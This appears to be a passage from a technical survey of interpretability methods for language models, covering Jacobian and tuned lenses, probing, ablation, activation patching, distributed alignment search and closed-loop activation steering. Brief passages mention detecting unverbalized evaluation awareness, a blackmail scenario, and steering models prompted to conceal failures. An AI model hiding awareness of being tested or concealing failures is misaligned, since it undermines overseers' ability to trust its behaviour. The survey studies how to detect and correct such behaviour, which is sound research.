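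The tuned lens skips intermediate steps because a map trained to match the output can use any early clue to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the layers, its matrix A is close to the identity and its readouts almost match the logit lens's once b is removed. Its lower KL divergence at these depths therefore comes almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input, and is not evidence that the layer contains information about the answer.

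The choice of target words also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens at the start of the assistant's turn to predict whether a model would emit a marker of evaluation awareness. The median AUROC across four benchmarks was close to chance (0.531) with Anthropic's readout and rose to 0.717 with a score built on an extended word list, though one benchmark stayed near chance.

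### Three bands of layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. In roughly the first third, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they show concepts related to the task. In the last few layers, they show the next token instead.

In one experiment, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, then "seven". In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying. When the model was not instructed to think about the target concepts, they almost never appeared.

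Several statistics change at about the same depths. The lens's top tokens rarely match the model's next token in the early layers, but do so somewhat more often in the middle and far more often at the end. In the middle band, the same top token also tends to persist across neighbouring positions, as a topic or a plan would. Gurnee and colleagues call this band a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which a small store of information is broadcast to many separate processes. They estimate that about 25 lens vectors are active at a time and that these account for at most 10% of the variance of the activations, so most of what a layer contains is outside the lens's readout.

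All of these statistics come from the lens, so the early band could be a fault of the lens rather than a stage in the model. Gurnee and colleagues also located the boundary without the lens. In sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for each country alone. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country's activation until the mixture crossed a threshold, then jumped to near the other's. Something in the model does change at that depth, but the experiment doesn't rule out concepts in earlier layers that a lens could identify.

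### Swapping two concepts

To test whether the direction of a top-ranked word affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the activation. Every token has a lens vector at each layer, namely its row of the matrix WJ. For a source token and a target token, they put the two vectors in the columns of a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and σ exchanges the two entries of c. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (5, 1, 2) would become (1, 5, 2). Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

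On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often.

In the median case, swapping the intermediate, such as the spider, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the spider swap doesn't work just because the spider vector contains some of the direction for "8", which would bypass the reasoning the swap is supposed to reveal. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depths.

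In a second check, Gurnee and colleagues computed concept vectors without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each vector into a part built from 25 lens vectors, which typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values, the success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the lens directions at later layers.

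The swap is less reliable across a wider range of questions. With 16 question types about countries, months, animals and number words, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly aligned with its lens vector, as number words tended to be. The swap also gives "ant" whatever value "spider" had. A natural prompt about ants might not produce that value, so a successful swap is weaker evidence that the unedited model uses the direction.

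Removing lens directions avoids inserting such values. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Doing this over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions.

A concept that appears in a model's readouts and can change some answers may play no part in others. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its readouts at similar rates whatever the task. After the concept "Spanish" was swapped with "French", the model named French as the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it must have used other information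 about the language for that task. This pattern held across eight passages.

### Early layers and longer words

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the noise in the first third comes from the model or the lens. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that the lens is at least partly responsible. If activations followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be exactly the best linear fit from an activation to the average of the final states at that and later positions. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and non-normality both grow with distance from the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects to the normality assumption because a few entries in real activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues improved the readout of intermediate concepts by using only the 10% to 20% of positions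 with the strongest effects, so averaging over all positions seems to add noise.

The R-lens tests the question more directly. It keeps the J-lens's formula but changes the backward pass, where errors can build up over many layers. It treats the denominator of each normalisation and the nonlinear factor in the feed-forward sublayers as constants, and divides the credit equally when two signals are multiplied.

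The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters). In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. On nearly all models, ablating R-lens directions reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than ablating J-lens directions did.

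So at least in these open models, some early layers contain nameable concepts that the J-lens misses. This is consistent with the mixed-countries experiment, because an activation can contain "Italy" at an early layer even if the model only resolves an ambiguous input later. Nobody has published an R-lens for Sonnet 4.5, so it is unknown how often the J-lens finds no concept in that model's early layers because of noise, and how often because the concept is absent.

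The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, combines a similar backward pass with a selective average. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the clusters so that the lens reveals known intermediate concepts on a set of practice questions. Clusters with incoherent readouts get a small or negative weight. Because the lens depends on labelled tasks, a good score on more questions of the same kind is weaker evidence than for the J-lens.

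In the middle layers, the choice between the logit lens and the J-lens can matter less. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for answers that Minerva-7B suppressed. In the middle band, the J-lens found them on 25 prompts, and the logit lens found them on 21 of those. In the early band, one lens found six that the other missed and missed four that the other found, which the paper attributes to noise.

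All of these lenses share a limitation because their readouts consist of single tokens. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which could be the start of "photoperiodism" or many other words. Even a clear list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" does not show how the concepts are related.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear, and corrected for the mean and covariance of activations over all the passages. In a blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed only "black", while the template lens showed "blackmail". Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, while swapping the first tokens of their names did not. But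 the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers must choose its vocabulary in advance.

### Replications and the GPT-2 dispute

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, including Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, though his lens used only 25 prompts. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he concludes that the lens detects something significant whether or not the comparison with a global workspace holds. He considers it more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so the difference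 in timing that Anthropic reports may not be equally clear in every model.

The J-lens did worse in tests on GPT-2. One independent replication measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the J-lens was ahead by only about one rank, 220 to 221. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked the token in the thousands. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 did not help. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens.

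Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J seemed to reverse the result, with the J-lens scoring better at 7 of 11 layers. But its top token took just nine different values across the 60 prompts, all of them generic filler such as a comma or a space. Common tokens are often the correct next token, so a lens can score well by ranking them highly on every input. The surviving entries belonged to two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are known to be abnormally large. This failure is visible in the number of distinct top tokens but not in the average rank.

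Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly on Sonnet 4.5. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because the lens is supposed to reveal what comes before the answer. That is a fair reply to the next-token test, but it is less convincing for a second GPT-2 test, in which the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead, because the lens's formula includes effects on later positions. Neither test used prompts with a known unspoken step, so neither tests the paper's main comparison. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens has worked best.

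*Anthropic's J-Lens* traces the problem in GPT-2 medium to a few dominant directions in J that give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Replacing J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable constant, improved next-token agreement at every layer. At layer 12 the score rose to 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Most of this improvement is expected, because the readout approaches the logit lens as λ grows. Only the gain above 0.275 suggests that J adds anything to the logit lens, and that evidence comes from one small model, with as few as 32 samples in some cases.

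## Testing whether the model uses what a layer encodes

A probe or a lens can show that information is readable at a layer. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers edit the activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. They either delete the information or replace it with the corresponding value from another input. Both edits can mislead, because an attempted deletion can leave the information in place, and a replacement can change the answer through a pathway that the unedited model does not use.

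### Deleting one direction

Direction ablation sets an activation's projection onto one direction to zero. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length one, the experimenter computes

h′ = h − (h · w)w

and lets the later layers continue from h′. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this leaves (1.44, −1.08). The original probe now gives the same result on every input.

If the model does much worse at its task after the ablation, researchers often conclude that it needed the information the probe decoded. If its performance doesn't change, they conclude that it didn't need that information. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information from the layer.

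Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated activations. Most of the networks had four layers, and each learned a task with a known running state, such as parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) or bracket depth (how many brackets are open). The new probes were as accurate as the old ones. For bracket depth in a transformer, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. For parity in Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Bracket depth had 11 possible values, so a probe could use up to ten independent directions. Even when Jiang deleted all of a probe's directions, a new probe recovered the accuracy.

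A two-number activation shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer stores a yes/no property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first number. The ablation gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the later layers take y from the first number, the model fails at its task even though y is still there. If they take it from the second, the model's output stays the same even though it depends on y completely. Ablating with a probe that weighted both numbers equally would have deleted both copies, so the example shows only that this failure is possible. The evidence that it occurred in these networks comes from the refitted probes.

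Ablating the probe's direction reduced the bracket-depth transformer's accuracy by close to a third. On parity, the same kind of ablation reduced accuracy by at most 4.9% in any of the small networks. Ablating a single direction measures how much accuracy a model loses when one format of the information is removed, so neither result shows whether the model needed the information itself.

Fitting the probe can also produce a false zero. Researchers usually rescale every entry of the activation to the same standard deviation before fitting. To convert the probe's direction back to the original scale, they divide each weight by the entry's standard deviation, which gives large weights to entries that hardly vary. The activations may barely differ along the resulting direction. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one,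 and ablating it reduced accuracy by 0.02%. Jiang considers such a result uninterpretable unless the direction carries at least three times as much variance as random directions do.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats the deletion until new probes fail. Elazar and colleagues used it in 2021 to test what a model needs, under the name amnesic probing. With Jiang's control added, the test has five steps:

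1. Train a linear probe on the layer's activations.
2. Project its direction out of every activation and train a new probe on what remains.
3. Repeat until no new probe beats chance, keeping a list of the deleted directions.
4. Run the model with all of these directions removed at that layer, and measure its accuracy on the task.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

In the two-number example, the first round deletes one copy of y and the second round deletes the other. The last step matters because deleting many directions damages a layer regardless of what they encode. Each of the small networks had 128 numbers per activation. For bracket depth, the procedure reached its limit of 100 deleted directions before the probes fell to chance, and deleting 100 random directions reduced the transformer's accuracy by more than half. The comparison is fairer at 32 directions,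 where deleting the ones found by the probe lowered the transformer's accuracy by 0.83 and deleting random ones lowered it by 0.04.

These costs are relative drops,

(clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance),

so 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing. On parity and a task about reordering three objects, where single-direction ablation had found almost nothing, erasure cost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.04. The earlier zeros had come from the method.

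Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models after fine-tuning them, using at most 256 of 768 directions. Chance is 0.5 for parity and 0.09 for bracket depth.

| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative drop, erasure | Relative drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
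| Bracket depth, Pythia-160M | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba-130M | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The parity results are the clearest. Erasing a subspace made Mamba lose 0.89 of its accuracy at the depth where deleting one direction had almost no effect. However, only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models reached chance before the limit, so the erasure was incomplete and a complete one might reduce accuracy further. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. The random subspaces used as controls matched the erased ones in size but not in variance. Jiang matched variance for single directions and found that deleting random ones still did almost no damage, but a subspace control of equal variance would be stricter.

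A successful erasure shows that the model cannot do the task without the deleted directions, but it does not show that the computation happens in them. Erasure also removes only the information that a linear probe can read. In one training run of the small Mamba network, new probes scored 0.514 on parity after 23 deletions, practically chance, yet the network still solved the task. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, or the network may not have needed it at that layer.

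### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

In Jiang's sweeps for bracket depth, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage several layers before the one where the probe scored highest, so the highest-scoring layer may not be the best place to intervene. Layers in the table are numbered from zero, and drops are relative, in per cent.

| Model | Most readable layer | Drop there | Most fragile layer | Drop there |
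|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 19 | 7 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46 |

For Mamba, the drop caused by ablation shrank from 46% to less than 1% over the last four layers, while the probe reached its highest accuracy. The sizes of the drops are uncertain, and for Pythia-410M the standard deviation across runs was larger than the mean. The gap between the layer where the probe is most accurate and the layer where ablation does the most damage is also specific to this task. On parity, both peaks were at Pythia-160M's last layer, and Mamba had no layer where the ablation clearly did more damage than ablating a random direction. Because the sweep deleted one direction at a time, it shows where the model is fragile but can't establish where it needs the information. Nobody has run a full erasure at every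 layer of these models to see whether the gap remains.

When several layers tie for the best probe score, an arbitrary choice between them can decide the ablation result. Jiang's four-layer Mamba reached a perfect score for bracket depth at more than one layer. In two of the four training runs, the layer chosen as best was layer 2, and ablating it reduced performance by 0.12 to 0.14. In the other two it was layer 3, and ablating it had no effect. Averaging the four results would have made this difference look like variation between the networks. Taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best score avoids this problem.

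### Where probing and ablation disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared probing and ablation in models trained on both text and images. They tested whether these models use representations shaped by vision when a task contains only text. For each model, they subtracted the average representation of images from that of text to get a direction, then removed that direction while the model worked on text-only tasks. One task was to decide whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, and a control task was to evaluate a logical expression.

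In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6, a difference of 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images. Removing the direction for its understanding path did not harm spatial tasks more than control tasks. The difference was −7.3 points, which is within the range for random directions.

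Removing the text-minus-image direction selectively disrupted spatial reasoning only in Chameleon, a difference that probes would not have predicted. A probe on the whole activation distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon and at least 0.999 in BAGEL's understanding path. Much of this accuracy comes from vocabulary, since one task contains words like "left" and the other words like "and". Zhang and colleagues therefore also probed navigation prompts alone, to predict whether the final position was ahead of the start or behind it. The accuracies were 0.842 for Chameleon and 0.825 for BAGEL's understanding path, against 0.67 for always giving the more common answer, so the spatial state was about equally readable in both.

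BAGEL's understanding path may still use this information despite the null result. Removing 16 directions from that path at once reduced accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks, but by 32.3 points on the control tasks, so these directions also carry information that other tasks depend on. BAGEL's generation path did have a single direction with a selective effect, of 16.8 points.

A direction can also strongly affect the model even when a probe can decode little from it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text-minus-image direction at layer 8 had a far stronger selective effect than any of 100 random directions. Yet a probe restricted to that direction barely distinguished the two tasks (accuracy 0.540), while probes on random directions averaged 0.825.

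### Replacing an activation

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, so the experimenter does not have to choose a value to represent deleted information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores an activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and inserts the stored activation at the same site. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the stored activation carried enough information to change it.

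If Paris is the answer of interest, the Eiffel Tower run is the clean run and the Colosseum run is the corrupted one. The usual score is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the logit of the clean answer, or its logit minus that of the corrupted answer. If Paris leads Rome by 4 in the clean run, trails by 2 in the corrupted run and leads by 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

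The direction of a patch determines what the result means, so a report of a patching experiment has to state it. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the answer, given everything else in that run. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean answer depends on the site. Suppose two sites each encode the landmark and the later layers need only one of them. Patching one clean activation into the corrupted run restores Paris, while patching one corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing. If the later layers need both sites, the first patch fails to restore Paris and the second removes it.

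Jiang patched clean activations into corrupted runs of the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, at the position where the model gives its answer. After layer 22, the patch recovered 97.5% of the difference in logits on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth. After layer 23, the last one, it recovered 100%, which was guaranteed because only the final readout follows. The layer 22 result is informative because layer 23 still had to process the patched activation alongside corrupted activations from elsewhere in the text. Deleting a single direction near this depth had almost no effect, which is compatible with the patching result because the patch replaces all 768 numbers in the activation, while the ablation removes only one direction.

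A probe and an edit can be compared only if both act on the same vector, which common software does not guarantee. In one widely used implementation, a Mamba layer returns its output separately from the residual stream that preceded it, and the stream after the layer is the sum of the two. An experimenter who saves only the returned residual stream gets the stream from one layer earlier. Jiang found that it differed from the true stream by 31% of its length in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end. For Pythia models, the standard list of activations ends with a vector taken after the final normalisation, whereas an edit to the last layer acts before it. Neither mismatch produces an error message. The mistake is most damaging in the last layers, where many claims about readability are made.

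### When a patch works by another route

A patch can also replace only the projection onto one direction v and leave the rest of the activation alone. With h_A as the activation from the source run and h_B as the one to edit, this coordinate interchange computes

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

Shih and colleagues use such a swap to test whether a claim's stated authority affects the answer. Researchers often find a suitable direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts v by gradient descent until the patch produces the desired output.

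Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three numbers, (x, 0, x), then outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

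Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though the third number is still 1. This happens because the inputs differ in the disconnected number, and patching along this direction turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant number, which takes a value it never has without patching.

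Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model has to complete the sentence with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward sublayer of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute little. Its hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, which the next matrix reduces to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected.

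They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. At 0% the preference is unchanged, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Preference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction trained with DAS in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
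| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction trained with DAS in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the feed-forward activation along one direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation, including that direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when its disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues consider this an interpretability illusion. They think the direction in the residual stream is faithful to the model's computation, partly because it kept most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed.

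Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first apply the test to the direction that carries the signal in the toy network, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

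This calculation depends on keeping the shortened vector at its length of 0.45. The formula for a patch along a direction requires a vector of length one, and scaling the shortened vector to that length gives the full 5. With that scaling, however, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test. The toy network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), so every direction that affects the output becomes this one when its disconnected part is removed. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test can tell faithful directions from illusory ones.

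Wu and colleagues also raise a broader objection that does not depend on the toy network. Activations from ordinary inputs vary along disconnected dimensions as well as connected ones, so they expect even a faithful direction to have a disconnected part, which they call a fact about the network's geometry. In GPT-2, the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting flipped answers is too strict a measure when several components contribute to one signal, since three components that each removed half of the preference would together reliably change the answer.

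Patching the direction gives 46.7%, while patching the whole activation gives −8%, and this contrast is the strongest evidence that something is wrong. One explanation is that the sublayer contains two signals about name position that normally cancel, and patching the direction changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because, by their analysis, such a pair would have to exist in every feed-forward sublayer between two components that communicate.

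Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching any learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the remaining parts moves the output in the opposite direction.

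Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, switching inputs changes it by (1, 0), and raising either number by 1 raises the output by 1. Patching the whole activation then raises the output by 1. The direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is about (0.92, 0.38), and patching along it changes the activation by (0.85, 0.35), which raises the output by 1.21. The increase is larger because this patch also changes the second number, which switching inputs never does. The example has the form of the illusion if the output depends only on the second number, because patching the whole activation then does nothing, while patching along (0.71, 0.71) still raises the output by 0.5.

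DAS usually trains a direction to raise the probability of the desired answer, so it favours such in-between directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS in six small models, and at 16,489 of 18,221 sites the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation. In one case, a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation at the verb after layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation at each site, so it is largely a product of the training objective.

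They recommend three steps for anyone reporting a learned direction:

1. Patch the whole activation at the same site, both alone and together with another part of the text, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference, and attribute any excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

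The check considers only the size of an effect, so it can miss a wrong direction. The illusory direction in the copying network would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The check would also flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, which removed 140.7% of the preference, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether an effect larger than the reference is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues suggest, evidence of latent causal structure. Either way, it is not evidence of what the unedited model does on those inputs.

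### Causal abstraction and maps that do the work

Patching can also test a hypothesis about a whole computation. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes a small causal model with named variables, such as "position of the repeated name", and uses an alignment map to match each variable to part of the network's activations. The researcher then copies that part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the network's answer changes as the causal model predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. According to Wu and colleagues, an accuracy of 100% means that the causal model faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. Scores are usually lower, and they consider the score of about 85% from earlier work on the language model Alpaca a strong result.

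The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if the map can be any function (summarised by Tanyel and Ayvaz). Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and outputs whether they differ. An early layer has only copied the bits, so its activation is (a, b). A researcher claims that this layer already contains the variable "a and b differ", and uses a nonlinear map from (a, b) to (whether they differ, b). The map is reversible, because b and the new variable together determine a.

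Suppose the input to edit is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0). The map turns them into (no, 0) and (yes, 0). Swapping in the source's first value gives (yes, 0), which the map converts back to the bits (1, 0). The network then outputs that the bits differ, as the hypothesis predicts. The same works for every pair of inputs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%, even though the map compares the bits and the layer does not.

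This resembles the problem with flexible probes, which can learn a task themselves. Allowing only linear maps rules out this example, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly and does not remove the problem entirely. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues, using a linear map, sometimes obtained an interchange accuracy above the network's own accuracy on the task and suspected that the map had learned part of the task.

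DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation on 29 language tasks in CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues. But Arora and colleagues also found that DAS produces effects in an untrained network, so they use a control from probing and subtract the score on a task with arbitrary labels. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that, with this correction, DAS is no more selective than patching the whole activation on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes.

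## Pushing layers towards a chosen target

The edits in the previous section deleted or replaced a value to test whether the model uses it. An experimenter can also choose a value in advance, push the activations towards it while the model runs, and measure how closely later layers follow. This is tracking in the same sense that a thermostat tracks a set temperature. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that engineers can govern a system they don't fully understand by measuring a few relevant quantities and correcting them as it runs.

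### Fixed pushes and setpoints

Steering means adding a chosen vector to activations to change the model's behaviour. The usual vector is a difference of means between two groups of prompts, and the experimenter adds a multiple of it at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv.

Researchers have used this to change how toxic or honest a model's answers are, and whether it follows its prompt or its memory.

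The number α sets the size of the push but not where the activation ends up. Suppose v has length one, the target projection is 5, and two tokens have projections of 2 and 6. A push of 3 moves them to 5 and 9, so the first token reaches the target and the second moves further past it. Engineers call such a push open-loop because it doesn't depend on measuring the current state.

A closed-loop method measures the projection first. The target is called the setpoint, s, and the tracking error at layer l is

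e(l) = s(l) − v(l) · h(l).

Adding e(l)v(l) moves the projection exactly to the setpoint, and Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) prove in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that no smaller change does so. At each layer, their setpoint is an adjustable constant times the distance between the two groups' mean activations. The setpoint has to vary across layers because activations have larger norms at some layers than at others.

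The formula guarantees that the projection equals the setpoint right after the edit, so that match is not a finding. The informative measurements come later, at the next layer before any new correction or in the text the model writes.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared a fixed push with two methods that measure each token first. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B under system prompts that told the model to conceal a failure or to dismiss people in distress. A probe supplied the direction of the push and a decision boundary. One method moves a token to the target only if its projection is below the boundary. The other reflects such tokens across the boundary, so the correction grows with their distance from it. With a boundary of 4, the first method moves the token at 2 to 5 and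 the second moves it to 6. Both leave the token at 6 unchanged.

All three methods made Llama's answers much more honest and compassionate, and worked best at layers 26 to 29. The fixed push reduced general capabilities the most and made the model repeat itself in longer conversations. The reflection method preserved capabilities best, and the target method reduced them only when steering Llama towards honesty. Some of the damage from a fixed push therefore seems to come from pushing tokens that need no correction.

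### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

Correcting one layer doesn't settle what happens further on, because later layers may shrink or amplify the change. Suppose each layer shrinks a feature to 80% of its value and a controller then adds a push u:

x(l+1) = 0.8x(l) + u(l).

The target is 10. A proportional controller pushes by a fixed fraction of the current error, for example u = 0.5(10 − x). Starting from 0, the value rises to 5, 6.5 and 6.95, and settles at 7.14. At that point the push is 1.43, which equals the amount the layer removes. The value can't stay at 10 because the error there would be zero, so the controller wouldn't push.

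This fraction is called the gain. Raising it reduces the remaining error but also causes oscillation. At a gain of 1.8, the value swings between 0 and 18 forever. Just below that gain, the value eventually settles, but only at about 9.

An integral term removes the remaining error by adding a multiple of the sum of all earlier errors. With a multiple of 0.1, the error in this example halves at every layer. The sum approaches 20, so the integral term approaches 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is the push needed to hold the value at 10 when the current error is zero.

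The table gives the value of x for different integral gains, with the proportional gain kept at 0.5.

| Layers passed | No integral term | Gain 0.02 | Gain 0.1 | Gain 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.70 | 7.50 | 10.50 |
| 4 | 7.09 | 7.56 | 9.38 | 15.05 |
| 28 | 7.14 | 8.86 | 10.00 | 9.94 |

All three integral gains would bring the value to 10 if the network had unlimited layers, but a real network has a fixed number. With a gain of 0.02, a 28-layer model would end with an error of more than 1. With a gain of 0.4, a four-layer model would end further from the target than it would without the integral term.

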